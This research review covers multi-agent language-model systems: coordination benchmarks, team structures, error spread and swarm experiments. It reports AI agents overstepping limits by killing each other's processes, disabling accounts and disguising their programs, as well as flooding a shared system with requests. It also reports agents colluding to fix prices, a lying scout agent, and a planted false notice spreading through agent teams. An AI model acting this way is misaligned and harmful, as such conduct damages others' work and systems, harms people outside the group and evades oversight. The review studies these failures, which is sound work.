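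For leader election and consensus, the agents had 2D + 1 rounds, where D is the diameter of the graph, which is enough for a message to reach the most distant agent and for a reply to come back. For the other tasks, networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents had 4, 5 and 6 rounds respectively. The 27 networks were small-world graphs, preferential-attachment graphs and Delaunay graphs (which join nearby points on a plane into triangles).

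Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average score, 0.80. The other models ranged from 0.26 to 0.70, and success generally fell as networks grew. All ten models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what agents can do now.

Grötschla and colleagues also ran one inexpensive model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on networks of 20 to 100 agents. It had solved 48 per cent of the small networks but almost none of those with 100 agents. The scoring could account for most of this drop, as with Yamaguchi's grids, because a single wrong answer makes the whole network count as a failure. Larger networks also tend to have larger diameters, which means more rounds and more messages for each agent to keep track of.

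The transcripts show that some networks failed because they agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out. In others, each agent assumed a strategy at the start and followed it without telling its neighbours. Agents generally believed what their neighbours told them, including mistakes about the shape of the network. They also helped other agents, for example by pointing out that two of them had chosen clashing colours.

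The colouring scores are low given that every agent always had a free colour to choose. The number of colours was one more than the largest degree, whereas people in the colouring experiments received only the minimum number needed. Agents may struggle because neighbours move at the same time, and two copies of one model may keep picking the same free colour. The same tendency would help in the consensus task, where agents have no starting values to reconcile, so copies that all favour 0 would succeed without exchanging a message.

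### The same tasks on other structures

*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) reused these tasks to compare structures while keeping the model fixed. It added a complete graph, a sequential pipeline and a hierarchy to the three graph families and tested up to 100 agents. Only the complete graph reached consensus consistently. At 100 agents, it also used fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process) because it ran for only 3 rounds instead of 11 or 15. It used 2.6 million tokens, compared with 5.7 million on a preferential-attachment graph and 10.7 million on a small-world graph.

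Orogat and colleagues explain that sparse graphs leave fragmented clusters that cannot merge. This is hard to accept, because they too allowed 2D + 1 rounds, enough for every agent to hear from every other. On the same three graph families, even the weakest of the ten models in the original benchmark solved 67 per cent of consensus tasks. The model, the prompts or chance may therefore have mattered as much as the structure. They ran each setting only once, and some results look like noise. On Delaunay graphs, for instance, agents elected a leader in medium and large networks but not in the smallest, which should have been easier.

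In the matching task with 50 agents, the complete graph scored 0.24, compared with 0.68 for preferential attachment. Each extra link in this task adds both a possible partner and a possible conflict, but the complete graph also had fewer rounds, which may have contributed to its low score. With 100 agents, colouring scores stayed between 0.81 and 0.98 on the three sparse graph families. These scores are not comparable with the original ones, because Orogat and colleagues marked only leader election and consensus as pass or fail. A network that scored 0.98 for colouring may still contain clashes that would count as failure under the original benchmark.

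### Teams and single agents

Abstract tasks make it easy to vary the graph but don't show whether a team is worth having. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six practical benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. They used four team structures:

- **Independent:** agents work alone, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
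- **Centralised:** an orchestrator assigns work and checks the results.
- **Decentralised:** every agent debates with every other.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs agents that can also talk to each other.

The table compares the average success of the worst and best structures with that of a single agent. The changes are relative, so the 81 per cent gain means that success rose from 35 to 63 per cent of tasks.

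| Benchmark | Single agent | Worst structure | Best structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web browsing | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 57% | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one agent can read regulatory news while another studies company filings and a third looks at operations. Crafting an object takes a few steps in a fixed order, so dividing the work only adds messages. These messages left less room for reasoning because Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total budget of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. A single agent took 7 turns on average, or about 670 tokens per turn, while hybrid teams took 44, or about 110.

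Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. These figures, which come from the agents' logs, estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how often teams fail. Independent teams failed at 63 per cent of tasks, only 1.2 times the 53 per cent rate for single agents. Members of an independent team never exchange messages, so their high figure cannot reflect errors passing from agent to agent, but nothing stops their errors from reaching the final output.

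In the paper's regression, amplification did not significantly predict success after controlling for other features of coordination (p = 0.66). Its interaction with the single agent's success rate was significant (p = 0.02), but not after a correction for testing 19 coefficients. The regression could hardly have separated the effect of amplification from those of overhead and redundancy, because each of these measures takes only five values, one per structure for all benchmarks.

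Kim and colleagues claim that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45 per cent of tasks. This threshold fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line tasks. They call this saturation effect their most robust finding, but the evidence for it is weaker than that suggests. The coefficient for single-agent success passes both of their statistical checks, but it shows only that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easier for teams. The coefficient for saturation, which combines single-agent success with team size, is only suggestive after correction.

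### A growth law for the number of agents

An earlier study had reached a much more optimistic conclusion. Qian, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, arranged agents on graphs with one-way links and no loops. An agent at each node produces a draft, a critic on each link suggests improvements, and the revised draft moves on. As the number of nodes n rose from 1 to 64, average quality followed an S-shaped curve:

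quality = γ / (1 + e^(−β(log n − α))) + δ

Here α, β, γ and δ are constants fitted to each type of graph. Quality rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off, usually at around a hundred agents. The largest networks had far more agents than nodes, because every link has its own critic agent. A fully connected network of 64 nodes has 2,016 links and therefore 2,080 agents.

The curve does not isolate the effect of adding agents. Each new link also adds at least two rounds of revision, so the numbers of agents and links and the total computation all rise together. Extra computation alone does not fully explain the gain, since majority voting with as many model calls improved performance by only 0.9 per cent. But repeated criticism by a single agent might account for much of it. Drafts also became 7.5 times longer between 1 and 16 nodes, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that some of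 their measures favour longer drafts.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Qian and colleagues used GPT-3.5 on static tasks, such as multiple-choice questions and short programs, and let total computation grow with the network. Kim and colleagues used newer models on tasks where each action changes what happens next, and kept the computation budget fixed as teams grew. In their regression, the number of agents had no significant effect by itself (p = 0.49). In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralised teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. Neither study supports a general law for how the number of agents affects performance.

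### How an error spreads

The shape of the graph matters more directly when agents repeat one another's mistakes. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed a single false claim through a network. Let s_i be the probability that agent i currently relies on the claim. In every round, each neighbour j that relies on it persuades agent i with probability β, the transmission rate. An agent that relies on it drops it with probability δ, the correction rate. This gives

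s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ)s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) [1 − Π_j (1 − βs_j(t))]

where the product runs over agent i's neighbours. The first term is the chance that the agent already relied on the claim and keeps it. The second is the chance that it did not and at least one neighbour persuades it.

While the claim is rare, products of small probabilities are negligible, and the equation simplifies to

s_i(t+1) ≈ (1 − δ)s_i(t) + β Σ_j s_j(t)

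The sum is the same build-up of influence that the spectral radius ρ measures, so the claim's reach is eventually multiplied by about 1 − δ + βρ per round. It grows if βρ > δ. For ten agents, the condition gives:

| Graph | Spectral radius | Growth per round if β = 0.1 and δ = 0.25 | Correction rate needed if β = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | × 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Star | 3 | × 1.05 | 1.11 |
| Complete | 9 | × 1.65 | 3.33 |

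With the illustrative rates in the third column, the claim dies out on the ring but spreads on the star and the complete graph. The last column uses the lowest transmission rate that Xie and colleagues found when fitting this equation to their agents. At that rate, even the maximum correction rate of 1 would not prevent early growth on the star or the complete graph.

The condition closely resembles the spectral condition for Q-learning, so adding agents is again harmless on a ring and harmful on a complete graph. But the links here carry messages rather than payoffs, and links that help agents agree also help them agree on something false.

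Xie and colleagues tested six widely used frameworks for building agent teams by planting a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams with a dedicated reviewer. The fitted correction rates were at most 0.025 and the transmission rates at least 0.37. At these rates, the condition predicts growth on any graph in which messages can return to their sender, so it could not distinguish safe structures from unsafe ones in these tests.

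The condition can also fail to predict that a claim will spread. In the one-way chain that Xie and colleagues tested, the claim reached 92 per cent of agents, because each agent needed to pass it on only once and hardly any dropped it. The formula predicts no growth on such a chain, because no message returns to an earlier agent and the spectral radius is therefore zero.

How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In two frameworks with a star structure, an error planted in the hub infected every agent, while an error planted in a worker infected only 16 per cent in one and 10 per cent in the other. The equation doesn't explain such a large gap, because with the rates fitted to the star (0.67 for transmission and zero for correction), an error from a worker should reach the hub within a few rounds and then everyone else. Probably the hubs checked what workers told them, while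 the workers trusted the hub. That would also fit the low error amplification of Kim and colleagues' centralised teams, whose orchestrators check the other agents' work.

### Trust among agents

It is unclear whether better models correct each other more. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026), four copies of a model, in different roles, decided one after another on synthetic credit applications. Small models agreed about 90 per cent of the time and corrected 20 per cent of earlier errors. Models with 70 billion parameters or more agreed over 99.9 per cent of the time and corrected almost no errors.

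Earlier speakers influenced later ones. The order of speaking changed the outcome, and approvals were lowest when the risk manager went first. High agreement alone does not prove that agents deferred to one another, since copies of one model may reach the same decision separately. The tests used older open models.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports the opposite trend in a test where errors were easier to catch. An agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest scout's report. Newer models detected the unreliable scout more often. When that scout lied frequently, Mythos 5 made about 85 per cent of decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. In the credit experiment, by contrast, all four agents saw the same application,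 so later agents had no new facts with which to challenge earlier ones.

Agents can also trust the group too much. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were divided among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of the other models only 17 to 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Every agent could address the whole group, so the failures came from what agents shared and how they weighed it. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that message boards have also helped agents spread unwanted behaviour in recent security incidents, though how much they helped is unclear.

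### Swarms on a shared project

Anthropic's largest experiments gave all agents a shared forum and varied how much they depended on each other. In one, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Agents could learn from each other, but an agent that missed a flaw did not damage the others' work. With the Mythos Preview model, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million.

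This comparison favours the swarm, because the separate agents had to search assigned parts of the core code, while about half of the swarm's finds lay elsewhere. Within the core code, both methods found a similar number of flaws per token. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so running both would still find more than either alone.

In the second experiment, swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, and this time each agent's code had to work with everyone else's. Agents proposed changes to the shared code in pull requests, which became part of the game only when someone merged them. Larger swarms merged a smaller share of their pull requests, and the drop was steep for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Their 80-agent swarms opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, and left most unmerged, often because the changes conflicted.

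Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely by avoiding shared work. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in the files it worked on. In graph terms, these agents removed interaction links instead of coordinating across them. Only Sonnet 5 merged a high share of its changes while working relatively often on other agents' files. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference.

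The merged share measures whether changes fit together, not their quality. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and steep learning curves. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the number of agents from that of the number of possible conflicts. If any two agents' changes can clash, 10 agents form 45 pairs and 80 agents form 3,160. If each agent had depended on only a small, fixed number of others, the merged share might have fallen much less as the swarm grew.

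Goals can also conflict outright. Anthropic told three copies of a model to each translate the same program into a different programming language, but did not tell them about one another. The agents soon concluded that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They killed each other's processes, disabled accounts and disguised their own programs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98 per cent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In some of these, one agent locked the others out and later restored their access. The agents that made peace had recognised that the others were following different instructions and were not hostile.

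### Identical agents, identical choices

Copies of one model in similar contexts tend to do the same thing. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branch the same name. When Anthropic asked a swarm to build something impressive, over half the agents chose one of two kinds of program, although they could have consulted each other. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, all agents settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

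Such uniformity changes how likely the group is to fail. Suppose each of 100 agents makes the right choice with probability 0.95. If their errors are independent, all of them are right only 0.6 per cent of the time, but at least one is almost certain to be right. If they always choose alike, both probabilities are 95 per cent. Uniformity therefore helps when every agent has to be right, but it removes the chance that one agent will catch another's mistake.

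Similar behaviour among agents is most dangerous when a choice is harmless if one agent makes it but harmful if many do. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run on the same model, but it still expects them to behave more alike than people would.

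A shared forum could let such agents agree on a protocol, but agents can also use agreements to harm everyone outside the group. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers in a market and told each to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the sellers still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.
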